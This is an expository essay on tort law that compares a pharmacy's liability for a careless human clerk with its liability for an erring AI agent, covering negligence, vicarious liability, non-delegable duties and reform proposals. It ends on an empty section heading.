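# The duties of a principal whose human employee errs and of one whose AI agent errs

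## One task, two delegates, and the ways a principal can be held responsible

A principal is a person or organisation that has a delegate carry out a task on its behalf. Until recently the delegate was nearly always a human, often an employee, and courts have developed detailed rules on when an employer must pay for harm an employee causes. Firms now also give tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human approval of each step. These agents also make mistakes, some of which hurt people. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) points out in *You could be liable for not using AI* that very few such cases have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore mostly reason from the older rules about employees, products and ordinary carelessness.

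The word "agent" means different things in law and in engineering. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, publishes "restatements" that summarise American common law. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. An AI agent does not agree to anything and is not a person in law, so it is an agent only in the engineers' sense. "Delegate" covers both the employee and the software without prejudging how courts should treat either.

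Suppose a mail-order pharmacy fills 100,000 orders a year. At one site, human clerks read each prescription, choose the tablet strength and release the parcel. At a second site, an AI agent does the same work. One day each site ships a patient a dose far above the one prescribed, and both patients end up in hospital with the same injury. The cases differ only in the delegate, so if law or morality treats the pharmacy differently in each, the delegate must be the reason.

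### What a patient must prove in negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2001) list four elements (duty, breach, causation and injury) and report that every American state uses this list, with perhaps two exceptions. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court connects duty and breach by requiring that the defendant had a duty to meet a certain standard of care and fell short of it.

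In negligence, duty is rarely hard to establish. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes a modern trend among American judges to treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. A pharmacy plainly owes that duty to the people who take its tablets.

Most of the argument is about breach. A court measures the defendant's conduct against a standard of care, which by default is reasonable care, or what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same position. The test is objective, so a clerk who tried hard but skipped a check that any sensible clerk would make has breached the standard. A pharmacy can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally lax because, as Choi notes, a whole industry can lag behind acceptable precautions. But nobody has to adopt research that is too new to be established in practice.

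To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the careless act. She cannot show this if she would have collapsed that evening even on the correct dose. She must also show that the harm was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of the carelessness.

Finally, there must be actual damage. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence in the legal sense. The same is true of a pharmacy that dispenses the wrong tablets if the customer notices and sends them back.

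The pharmacy example involves bodily harm because negligence law protects people and property much better than it protects against purely financial losses. Lawyers call a loss of money without any injury to person or property "pure economic loss", and the Texas Supreme Court (2014) described a long common-law tradition of restricting recovery for it. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, gives two good reasons for the restriction. People can often divide financial risks by contract, and financial losses can spread with no obvious stopping point. If a careless bus driver runs over a hockey team's goalie, the team loses ticket sales but generally cannot recover them from the driver.

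In the pharmacy example, the injured patient can claim her hospital bills and lost wages because they follow from a bodily injury. Her employer, who loses a client while she is away, will usually get nothing. Farnsworth warns against turning this into a blanket rule, since clients do recover purely financial losses from negligent lawyers and accountants, for instance. Protection against purely financial loss is therefore weaker and less consistent than protection against bodily injury. Even so, an example about an AI agent that issued bad refunds would confuse whether the kind of delegate matters with whether the kind of loss is recoverable at all.

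Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so there is no question of breach. Suppose the pharmacy trained its staff well, maintained its scanners and double-checked dangerous drugs, but the patient still received the wrong dose. Those precautions would give the pharmacy a good defence to a negligence claim, but they are irrelevant under strict liability, although the patient must still prove that the pharmacy's tablets injured her. Raising the standard of care is therefore different from imposing strict liability, even if a very high standard can come close to it in practice.

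### Two routes to the principal

The patient injured by the clerks' mistake can hold the pharmacy liable in two ways. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment (roughly, conduct closely enough tied to the job), even when the employer did nothing wrong. Direct liability rests on the principal's own fault, such as careless hiring, training or supervision. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching texts, illustrates direct liability with someone who hires a pizza courier knowing that the courier always drives blindfolded.

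Vicarious liability is strict only in that the employer need not be at fault. For the pharmacy to be vicariously liable, the patient must still show that the clerk was careless.

In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the California Supreme Court decided how the two routes fit together. A car had clipped a truck driven by Jose Carcamo, flown over the highway divider and badly injured Dawn Diaz. The jury put 45 percent of the fault on the car's driver, 20 percent on Carcamo, and 35 percent on his employer, Sugar Transport, for hiring and keeping a man with a poor record. The trial court then held Sugar Transport liable for 55 percent of the $5 million in non-economic damages, its own share plus Carcamo's. The Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial. It held that once an employer admits vicarious liability, it is liable only for the employee's share, and the hiring claim is barred. It also held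 that careless hiring creates no liability unless the employee then drives carelessly, however bad his record. But the court left open the possibility of liability for employer negligence that does not depend on the driver's, such as supplying a defective vehicle.

That exception matters a good deal for the pharmacy's second site. An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, because it is not a legal person. If courts treat it like the driver in *Diaz*, there is no careless employee, which both claims required. If they treat it like the truck, the patient can argue that the pharmacy was negligent in choosing or maintaining its equipment.

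English lawyers have recently taken a position close to the second view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises it, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, though an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses one. Certain duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, bind the principal regardless of who or what does the work. Otherwise the patient's main option is a claim in direct negligence. According to Mandagere, a court would then consider which AI the defendant deployed and how it was tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps in selecting it, and whether using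 AI for the job was reasonable at all.

At the clerks' site, the pharmacy pays for a careless slip even if its managers were blameless. At the AI site, if courts follow the Taskforce and no special duty applies, the patient has to show that the managers were at fault. A firm could then reduce its exposure to lawsuits by replacing clerks with software, without making patients any safer. Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this kind of result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not, in general, reduce anyone's duty of care, and that the people and companies that use the AI agent should be responsible for its conduct.

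How much "stricter" a proposed duty is therefore depends on what it is compared with. A rule that made the pharmacy pay without fault for its AI agent's errors would be much harsher than ordinary negligence, but only slightly harsher than the liability the pharmacy already bears for its clerks.

### Deployer and developer

The pharmacy probably did not build its AI agent. The deployer is the principal who puts an AI agent to work, and the developer is whoever built it. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Under its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

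The developer trains the system and decides how it behaves in general. The pharmacy decides whether the system handles blood thinners or only vitamins, whether a pharmacist looks at its output, and when to switch it off. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the cause of harm is somebody's use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it. This is a reason to start with the deployer, but the developer still matters because its testing and warnings affect what a deployer can reasonably know.

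A firm's legal position changes when it holds both roles. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products that injure people. Software counts as a product, and manufacturers include AI developers and firms that develop products for their own use. A firm that substantially modifies somebody else's product and puts it into service can also become a manufacturer. A pharmacy that built its own dispensing agent would be a manufacturer under these rules, but one that used an off-the-shelf agent would not, and the patient would have to rely on national law for any claim against it.

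California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies to both roles. It bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and a patient suing in negligence must still prove negligence.

### Four meanings of "a stricter duty"

People who want stricter duties for deployers may be asking for more care, for liability without fault, for a lighter burden of proof for the victim, or for heavier moral blame. A good argument for one of these demands can be a poor argument for another.

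Demanding more care means raising the standard of care while keeping negligence as the test. For example, a sensible pharmacy might have a pharmacist check one in ten of the AI agent's orders, but the law could require a check of every order. Innkeepers and common carriers, such as railways, have traditionally owed their customers "utmost care". Choi is sceptical about extending this duty to AI developers. Many courts and commentators doubt that anyone can meaningfully distinguish degrees of care, and without clear limits utmost care risks becoming strict liability in practice. This concern seems just as strong for deployers, unless the extra care consists of specific steps that a court can check.

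Liability without fault does not depend on the pharmacy's own conduct. An employer already bears this liability for a clerk's negligence, and a manufacturer in the European Union bears a similar liability for defects in its products.

Easing the burden of proof changes who loses when evidence is missing, without changing the underlying duty. In an ordinary American negligence case, the patient must show that her account is more likely true than not, which is hard when the relevant facts are inside a company's software. Under the European Union's product liability rules, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she does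 not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant may rebut each presumption. English judges take a milder approach. When the defendant's own breach of duty created the gap in the evidence, they read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the example of a developer that failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

Moral blame and liability can each exist without the other. Choi's red-light driver behaved badly but owes nobody compensation, while an employer who did everything right can still owe compensation for a clerk's slip. Whether a deployer deserves more blame than an employer therefore depends on how it behaved or what it chose to risk, not on the size of the damages award.

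The differences are clearest when the pharmacy was careful. Suppose it chose its AI agent with care, tested it thoroughly, monitored its output and kept complete records, but a patient was still poisoned. If the law requires more care, the outcome depends on whether the pharmacy omitted an extra step, such as the check on every order. If liability is strict, the pharmacy pays. If the law only eases the patient's burden of proof, the pharmacy probably wins because its records let it rebut the presumption, and the rule would mainly affect a competitor that kept no logs. It is hard to blame the pharmacy unless giving this task to an AI agent was itself wrong. The opacity of AI systems is therefore a fairly direct reason to help patients with proof, but making the careful pharmacy pay requires further argument.

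## When an employer pays for an employee's wrong without being at fault

The patient injured at the pharmacy's first site can win without proving that its managers were at fault. She has to show that the clerk was an employee and committed a legal wrong against her, and that the wrong was closely enough linked to the clerk's job. American lawyers often call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

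### What the patient has to prove

Whether someone is an employee depends mainly on control. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, people who act for a principal are employees if the principal has a right to direct how they do the work. The principal need not use that right, so a pharmacy that leaves its clerks alone all day still employs them. Employees need not be paid, so a volunteer on the packing line could also make the pharmacy liable.

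The wrong will usually be negligence. An error alone is not enough, because careful people make errors too. Suppose a doctor types 50 milligrams where she meant 5, and 50 is a dose that doctors do sometimes prescribe. Any sensible clerk would send out the tablets. The patient falls ill, but the clerk has met the standard of care, so there is no employee's wrong for the pharmacy to pay for. (The patient may still have a claim against the doctor.)

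If the patient does prove a wrong with the right link to the job, the pharmacy can't defend itself by showing that it hired and trained the clerk carefully. Careful hiring helps an employer only against a claim of direct liability. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the employer was a non-profit foundation that ran two homes for emotionally troubled children, where staff stood in for parents, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. The foundation checked one man before hiring him and was told that he was suitable, but he was a paedophile. It dismissed him after confirming that he had abused a child in one of its homes, and a criminal court later convicted him on 19 counts of sexual abuse. The Supreme Court of Canada still held the foundation vicariously liable, and refused to make an exception for charities.

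### How close the wrong must be to the job

Under section 7.07, an employee acts within the scope of employment while doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A nightclub bouncer who hits a customer partly from temper and partly to clear the doorway is therefore still within the scope of employment, because he acts partly for his employer.

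Most American courts use some version of this test, which Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, calls the "motive test". It almost always defeats claims over sexual assault, since the employee is hardly ever trying to help the employer. Geistfeld describes a 2023 case in Utah in which a chronic-pain patient alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication if she refused him sex. The state's supreme court upheld the dismissal of her claim against his employer because his alleged conduct was not the general kind of work he had been hired to do. But the job gave him power over her prescriptions, and Geistfeld objects that the motive test leaves this out.

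The Canadian court took a different approach in *Bazley*. A judge there asks whether the employer's business, and the duties it gave the employee, materially increased the risk of the wrong. Merely bringing the employee and the victim to the same place at the same time is not enough. For intentional wrongs, the Supreme Court of Canada listed five factors, without meaning the list to be complete:

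- the opportunity the job gave the employee to abuse his power
- how far the wrong may have furthered the employer's aims
- how far it was related to friction, confrontation or intimacy inherent in the business
- how much power the job gave the employee over the victim
- how vulnerable the potential victims were

The abuse in *Bazley* did not further the foundation's aims, but the other factors pointed strongly towards liability. A court applying section 7.07 to the same facts would probably have found for the foundation.

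Even in Canada, the wider test is not clearly established. The court decided a second abuse case, *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, on the same day as *Bazley*, as the legal scholar Dan Priel explains in York University's *Vicarious Liability* (2023). The employee had befriended children at work, then invited them home and abused them there. The majority refused to hold the employer liable, because the acts were the opposite of his job and took place in his home outside working hours. Justice McLachlin, who wrote *Bazley*, dissented. Priel thinks the precedents quite possibly favour the narrower approach, although *Bazley* is cited about twice as often.

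American law may move slightly toward Canadian law. Lynam, Sand and Adams (2025), in *Mitigating Employer Liability Risk Under Sex Assault Rule*, report that the American Law Institute approved a special rule on sexual assault in May 2025, which will apply only where courts adopt it. The rule, as quoted in Mondaq's *American Law Institute Endorses Novel Vicarious Liability Tort for Employee Sexual Assaults*, covers particularly vulnerable victims, such as patients and prisoners. It requires that the job create a reasonably foreseeable risk of sexual assault, that the employer have given the employee substantial power or influence over the victim, and that the assault happen during work or conduct that the employer controls. The Institute acknowledges that no such rule existed before. McLoud (2026) links the rule to growing public awareness of how much harm sexual assault does.

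### Why a blameless employer should pay

The most obvious reason to make the employer pay is to compensate the injured person. A pharmacy clerk whose mistake puts someone in hospital rarely has the money to pay for the harm, while the pharmacy probably does, and it can buy insurance or spread the cost across its prices. But this reason alone would also justify making any rich bystander pay.

The Supreme Court of Canada therefore added an argument from fairness, which lawyers call enterprise risk. An employer brings a business into the community that carries certain risks, and often profits from it. When a member of the public is injured as a result of one of those risks, it is fairer for the employer to bear the loss than the victim, even if the employer made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

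The court's other main reason was deterrence. An employer can often prevent more accidents than negligence law gives it reason to prevent. It might be following an industry standard that is too low, or taking reasonable care while cheap further precautions remain available. Suppose a second barcode scan would cost the pharmacy $20,000 a year and avoid $50,000 a year in injuries, but no competitor uses one. A patient might struggle to prove that omitting the scan was negligent. If the pharmacy has to pay for its clerks' careless mistakes even when it isn't at fault, it has a financial reason to add the scan.

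These reasons also suggest where liability should stop. The court gave the example of a security guard who commits arson for his own amusement. An employer can do little to prevent such a random act short of closing down or dismissing everyone. Making the employer pay would turn it into what the court called an "involuntary insurer".

Priel is wary of how casually judges invoke deterrence. In practice, deterrence often means monitoring employees more closely, perhaps down to every keystroke, and in some jobs monitoring may be unable to prevent the wrong.

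Geistfeld raises a more basic objection to enterprise risk, arguing that if injuries were simply a cost of doing business, firms should pay for every injury they cause, even when no employee was careless. The law has never accepted such broad liability. *A Critique of the Enterprise Risk Theory of Vicarious Liability* (2019) also concludes that the theory cannot adequately explain the doctrine's scope. It notes that Australia's High Court seems to have abandoned the theory after showing some interest in it, and that some members of the UK Supreme Court have expressed reservations.

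The objection seems right. Enterprise risk explains fairly well why the employer should pay rather than some other solvent party, but not why an employee must first have done something wrong. A better explanation is that the victim already has a claim against the employee, and vicarious liability gives her a second defendant who can afford to pay it. On this view, the doctrine was not meant to cover all the harm a business does.

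Geistfeld would keep vicarious liability but base it on ordinary tort principles. An employer that puts people to work foreseeably creates a risk that some of them will be careless or overzealous, so it should be liable for those wrongs. If an employee commits a wrong for purely personal reasons, Geistfeld would ask whether the job raised the risk of that wrong above its level outside the workplace. This approach has the advantage of covering both the careless clerk and the abusive carer with one principle, but he is proposing a change, and most American courts still look to the employee's motive.

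### The careless clerk

Under any of these tests, carelessness on the job rarely falls outside the scope of employment. Suppose the pharmacy's manual tells clerks to scan every bottle, and a clerk in a hurry skips the scan and sends out the wrong strength. She broke the rules, but she was still doing her assigned work. Priel gives the example of a parcel driver who injures a pedestrian during a delivery, and treats the employer's liability as nearly as straightforward as if the employer had ordered the wrong. If disobedience took an employee outside the scope of employment, a firm could escape most claims by writing a strict manual.

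The difficult cases involve employees who are careless while doing something of their own. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, the Arizona Supreme Court applied its usual test to negligent driving by an employee who was travelling out of town for work. Under that test, driving falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of action that does not further the employer's purposes and that the employer neither controls nor has a right to control. A pharmacy clerk who injures a cyclist while on a private shopping trip would probably be acting outside the scope of employment, so the cyclist could sue only the clerk.

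### The vengeful auditor

*WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, describes the case of Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor for the British supermarket chain Morrisons. Skelton had been using the company's mail room without permission for a side business in health supplements. In July 2013 he received a verbal warning after one of his packages spilled a white powder and caused a panic. He developed what the trial judge found to be an irrational grudge. That November, Morrisons gave him the routine task of sending payroll data for its whole workforce to the external auditors. He sent it but kept a copy, and in January 2014 he put the data, including names, addresses, salaries and bank details, on a public file-sharing website.

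The leak affected around 100,000 people, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons for distress. The trial judge found that Morrisons had adequate controls in all but one respect and had not carelessly permitted the misuse. The powder incident gave it no reason to distrust Skelton with personal data. The judge still held Morrisons vicariously liable, reasoning that it had put Skelton in the position of handling the data and that what followed was an unbroken chain of events. The Court of Appeal agreed.

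The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). English courts use a "close connection" test. The wrong must be so closely connected with what the employee had authority to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, and publishing it online was not part of that task. Neither an unbroken chain of events nor the opportunity his job had given him was enough by itself to establish the connection. It mattered a great deal whether he was acting on his employer's business or for purely personal reasons, and Skelton was pursuing a "personal vendetta".

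The result would very likely be the same under Section 7.07, since the employee did not intend the leak to serve any purpose of Morrisons. The result under the Canadian test is harder to predict. In *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Ari*, a recent case that Priel discusses, a claims adjuster looked up customers' private information and sold it. The province's Court of Appeal relied heavily on *Bazley* and held the insurer vicariously liable. Priel doubts that the case fits the majority's view in *Jacobi*. Both employees misused data for their own ends, so the different results seem to depend largely on whether judges give more weight to what the employee was trying to do or to what the job made possible.

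Skelton's employer had behaved about as well as a pharmacy whose clerk misreads a label. But it escaped liability because of Skelton's state of mind, which the people whose bank details he published could neither see nor influence.

### The driver who falls ill

An employee can also cause serious harm without committing any wrong. In *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997), a lorry driver named Terence Tarleton failed to take a bend and crashed into a shop. He did not know that he had a malignant insulinoma, a tumour that starved his brain of glucose. His condition came on gradually, and he had already had two minor incidents that day.

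An earlier English decision, *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), suggested that a driver with even partial control of the vehicle remained liable if he drove badly. The Court of Appeal in *Mansfield v Weetabix* doubted this and held that a gradual loss of ability could excuse a driver as long as he was unaware of it. Lord Justice Leggatt compared Tarleton with a reasonably competent driver who did not know that his ability to drive was impaired. He said that ignoring the illness would amount to strict liability. Tarleton had therefore not breached his duty, so there was no negligence by him for which his employer could be liable.

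American law has a similar rule. Under section 11(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, quoted by the Washington Court of Appeals in *Sartin v. Estate of McPike*, a person's conduct during sudden physical incapacity is negligent only if that person could reasonably have foreseen the incapacity. Relevant evidence includes how often and in what circumstances the person had been incapacitated before, whether treatment should have controlled the problem, and what a doctor had advised.

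Alonzo McPike, the driver in *Sartin*, was 58 and had driven buses for Pierce Transit for about 18 years. In May 2015 his heart stopped while he was driving, and the bus hit another vehicle. He had diabetes, high blood pressure and severe sleep apnea, and a medical examiner had noted an irregular heartbeat four months earlier. But he had never lost consciousness while driving, and his doctors had judged him fit to drive. The court concluded that he could not reasonably have foreseen the cardiac arrest. A separate claim that Pierce Transit should have monitored his health failed because there was no evidence that extra examinations would have stopped him from driving.

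In *Beasley v. Amburgy* (2001), a Tennessee court found no proof that a driver should have foreseen his blackout, and considered it obvious that his employer was therefore not vicariously liable. In *Elliott v. Monger* (2024), decided by the Tennessee Court of Appeals, a transport van driver had a heart attack and hit an oncoming car. He had gone to hospital with dizziness about six weeks before the crash, and three days before it he had visited an urgent care clinic, where staff diagnosed a virus. A cardiologist testified that the symptoms may, in retrospect, have come from a blocked artery, but that neither the driver nor the people treating him should have known. The claim against the driver failed, so the claim against his employer did too.

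Drivers cannot rely on this defence if they had enough warning. Carrier Management (2023) reports a Massachusetts case in which a driver with untreated sleep apnea lost consciousness and hit a bus. An appeals court sent the case back for a decision on whether he should have foreseen losing consciousness, and said that a driver can be liable even without a diagnosis or a doctor's advice to stop driving.

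The law is much less lenient about mental illness. In *Gioia v. Ratner* (2016), a man who had been delirious relied on an earlier case that excused a driver for an unforeseeable seizure. The Massachusetts Superior Court applied section 11(c) of the same restatement, under which an adult's mental or emotional disability has no bearing on whether his conduct was negligent. So a pharmacy would not be vicariously liable for a clerk who unforeseeably faints onto the controls of a packing machine, but it could be for a clerk who operates the machine wildly while delirious. Neither clerk is much to blame, and it is hard to find a principle that cleanly separates them. Bogle (2022) writes in *Involuntariness in negligence actions* that lawyers poorly understand how involuntary conduct relates to mental and physical incapacity.

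The illness cases also raise a problem for the enterprise-risk argument. A company that runs hundreds of buses for decades can expect that a driver will occasionally be careless and that one will occasionally collapse at the wheel. It can insure against both risks, and the people in a vehicle the bus hits are equally innocent in either case. Yet if the driver could not have foreseen the collapse, those people have no vicarious claim against the company.

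### Contractors, and duties that stay with the hirer

A principal usually does not have to pay for the wrongs of an independent contractor, someone who does the work as a separate business. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, who works the owner's hours and follows the owner's instructions, with an electrician who comes to fix the store's lights. The electrician sets his own hours and fees, uses his own tools and does the job as he sees fit. English law makes a similar distinction. In a 2020 case about Barclays Bank, which Hailsham Chambers (2020) summarises, Lady Hale asked whether the wrongdoer was in business on his own account or in a relationship "akin to employment" with the defendant.

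Control explains much of this rule. The store owner cannot easily make an electrician's wiring safer by supervising it, but the electrician can work more carefully, charge for the extra time and carry his own insurance. The rule is less convincing when a large firm hires a small contractor for work central to its business. A pharmacy that hands its deliveries to a courier company still profits from the driving they require. If the courier company is uninsured, an injured pedestrian may recover nothing from it, and to recover from the pharmacy she will normally have to prove that the pharmacy itself was careless, perhaps in choosing that courier.

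The main exception concerns non-delegable duties. Despite the name, the principal may hire someone else to do the work, but it remains responsible for whether that person takes proper care. Careful selection of the contractor is no defence. Courts keep these duties to limited situations. Familiar American examples involve unusually dangerous work and the safety of premises open to the public. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example was a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely.

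Suppose such a hospital brings in an anaesthetist who runs her own practice, and she carelessly gives a patient too large a dose. The hospital has then failed in its own duty to the patient, so the patient can recover damages from the hospital even though the anaesthetist was never its employee. The patient would still have to show that the anaesthetist's treatment fell below the standard of care.

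## Whether the employer's strict liability extends to an AI agent

The pharmacy's second site has no clerk whose carelessness the patient could prove, so she can hold the pharmacy strictly liable as an employer only if the law treats the AI agent as it would a clerk.

### The argument from legal personality

The argument against extending the rule to AI agents is that employers are strictly liable only for wrongs their employees commit, and an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong. Such a wrong is the breach of a legal duty, and only legal persons (human beings and bodies such as companies) owe legal duties. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its deployer would be liable only for the deployer's own fault.

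Lavy and colleagues take this position in their statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). That may be why Mishcon de Reya expects English courts to find the statement persuasive.

The argument seems sound as an account of current law. To avoid its conclusion, a judge would have to recognise a new kind of legal person or stop requiring a wrong by the delegate, and either would be a large step without legislation. Strict product liability doesn't fill the gap in England either. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not pure software. The Law Commission, which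 advises on law reform, plans to review the Act.

The argument doesn't change an employer's liability for its human staff. Suppose a pharmacist has to approve each order the AI agent prepares, and she approves a dangerous one without looking at it. She was careless, so the pharmacy is vicariously liable for her. Awkwardly, the pharmacy could avoid this liability by removing the human reviewer. Removing her might be negligent, particularly where the drugs are dangerous, but the patient would have to prove that it was.

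Non-delegable duties are the main exception. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. A hospital pharmacy could therefore face very different claims from a mail-order pharmacy that runs the same software.

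Even the hospital's patient needs a way to show that the software performed badly. Unlike an outside anaesthetist, software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the Taskforce's example relies on a defect in the software. Every proposal to extend the employer's liability to AI agents needs a similar substitute for carelessness.

### What the pharmacy would save by automating

Suppose each of the pharmacy's sites injures 20 patients a year through mistakes that would be careless if a clerk made them, and the average claim is worth $50,000. The pharmacy owes $1 million a year for the clerks' site. If only one in five patients injured at the AI site can prove that the managers were careless in choosing or monitoring the system, the pharmacy owes $200,000 for that site. It saves $800,000 a year, though its patients are no safer. The AI agent could injure 100 patients a year before the pharmacy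 owed as much for it as for the clerks.

Diamantis (2022) asserts in *Employed Algorithms* that some corporations have already noticed this loophole and are rapidly automating parts of their business to limit their liability. Lower wage bills are probably a bigger motive in most cases. But the saving on liability distorts the choice even if no one intends it, because a firm comparing the two sites will see lower costs at the second and may never ask how much of the difference comes from injured patients bearing their own losses.

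A lighter rule for AI agents would reward a pharmacy for automating whether or not the software is better than the clerks. The rule might encourage a change that benefits patients if the AI agent injures far fewer people than the clerks did. But a pharmacy with a much safer AI agent would also save money under the employer's rule, because it would have fewer injuries to pay for.

### Keeping the duty the same

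Ayres and Balkin observe that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. Many legal rules depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and the best reason for such rules is that they protect human freedom. For example, speakers who had to pay damages for every honest mistake about a politician might stop criticising politicians. Software has no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would judge its behaviour by external standards, such as reasonable care, and make the people who use it responsible for meeting them. If a human adviser would owe a client the highest standard of care, a company that gives the adviser's job to software should owe the same.

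The principle that automation should not reduce anyone's duty of care is attractive because it requires only equal treatment, but it is ambiguous. The pharmacy owes its patients reasonable care at both sites, so in one sense automating does not change its duty. However, it does remove the pharmacy's additional strict liability for its clerks' carelessness.

Ayres and Balkin seem to want equal treatment there too, because they describe *respondeat superior* as a special case of the responsibility they would place on users of AI. Yet their discussion of defamation is closer to ordinary negligence. They compare a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, so the victim would have to show that the designers were negligent. The principle therefore supports strict liability for the pharmacy only if "duty of care" includes everything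 an employer is liable for, and they leave that open.

### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for applying the employer's rule to AI agents. She relies partly on the familiar reasons of compensation and deterrence, and thinks compensation matters particularly here because an AI agent owns nothing and so can't pay damages itself. Strict liability also affects how much the principal uses the system. In negligence, a court mostly asks whether the pharmacy took proper precautions with the orders it sent through the AI agent. A pharmacy that must pay for the harm even if it took those precautions has a reason to consider sending fewer orders that way.

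Lior contrasts two ways to decide who the "employer" is. Israeli agency legislation focuses on the task and who authorised it, while the American definition of agency focuses on who controls the agent. She prefers the American approach because an AI agent works for its principal continuously instead of carrying out one errand. Her example is a robot guard that runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. If the centre sets the patrol route and can monitor the robot, the centre is the principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. The child's family could then recover from both under joint and several liability.

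By the same reasoning, the pharmacy would be a principal, perhaps together with the developer. Lior accepts that the pharmacy's liability would "technically" be primary, not vicarious, since nobody else is liable first. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it can matter to the pharmacy, whose insurance might cover only one kind of liability.

Lior admits that the analogy is partly false, because AI systems are not really servants. She also thinks that people who reject the analogy should still accept strict liability. This suggests that her case rests mainly on incentives and compensation, which could support a harsher rule than the one for employees. In the earlier example, a doctor mistakenly prescribes a plausible dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5, and the pharmacy owes nothing if a careful clerk sends out the tablets. Lior wants strict liability for an AI agent's harmful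 actions and does not say that the agent must have behaved worse than a careful human. Read literally, her rule would make the pharmacy liable if an AI agent sent out the same tablets.

Diamantis stays closer to employment law. He defines an "employed algorithm" as one that a corporation substantially controls and substantially benefits from. He would hold the corporation liable for harm caused by such an algorithm just as if a human employee had caused it. In the 50-milligram case, that should mean no liability.

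Both parts of his definition have counterparts in existing law. Control is the main difference between employees and contractors, and benefit is part of the enterprise-risk argument. The pharmacy clearly benefits from its AI agent. Its control is more debatable if it rents the agent from a developer that can change the underlying model overnight. The pharmacy still decides which prescriptions the agent handles and when to stop using it, which is probably enough control to justify the label. A small shop with a standard subscription and few settings would be a harder case.

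Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, is more guarded. He argues that algorithms are neither natural events nor people, which makes it appealing to hold a third party vicariously liable for them. But he sets demanding criteria, including good outcomes and a realistic prospect of adoption, and concludes that most of the available liability models fail them.

Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) responds most directly to the argument from legal personality. He sees tort law as a system of corrective justice, in which a person who wrongs another must repair the resulting loss. If unpredictable software injures someone and no human behaved wrongly, tort law treats the injury much like storm damage, and the victim bears the loss. Huberman thinks this misdescribes machines that people deploy to act for them. He would classify these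 machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood" and hold their deployers liable for harm the machines wrongfully cause in the course of deployment.

Roman law did not recognise slaves as legal persons, yet it held masters liable for some of their business dealings. When a slave traded with a fund the master had set aside, the master's liability could be limited to the value of that fund. This precedent shows that a legal system can attribute the acts of an agent that is not a legal person to somebody else. It doesn't help in judging an AI agent's acts, because slaves were human and a Roman judge could assess their conduct by human standards.

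A legislature could adopt Huberman's category tomorrow. It would then have to tell courts how to decide when software has behaved wrongfully.

### Judging the software instead of the firm

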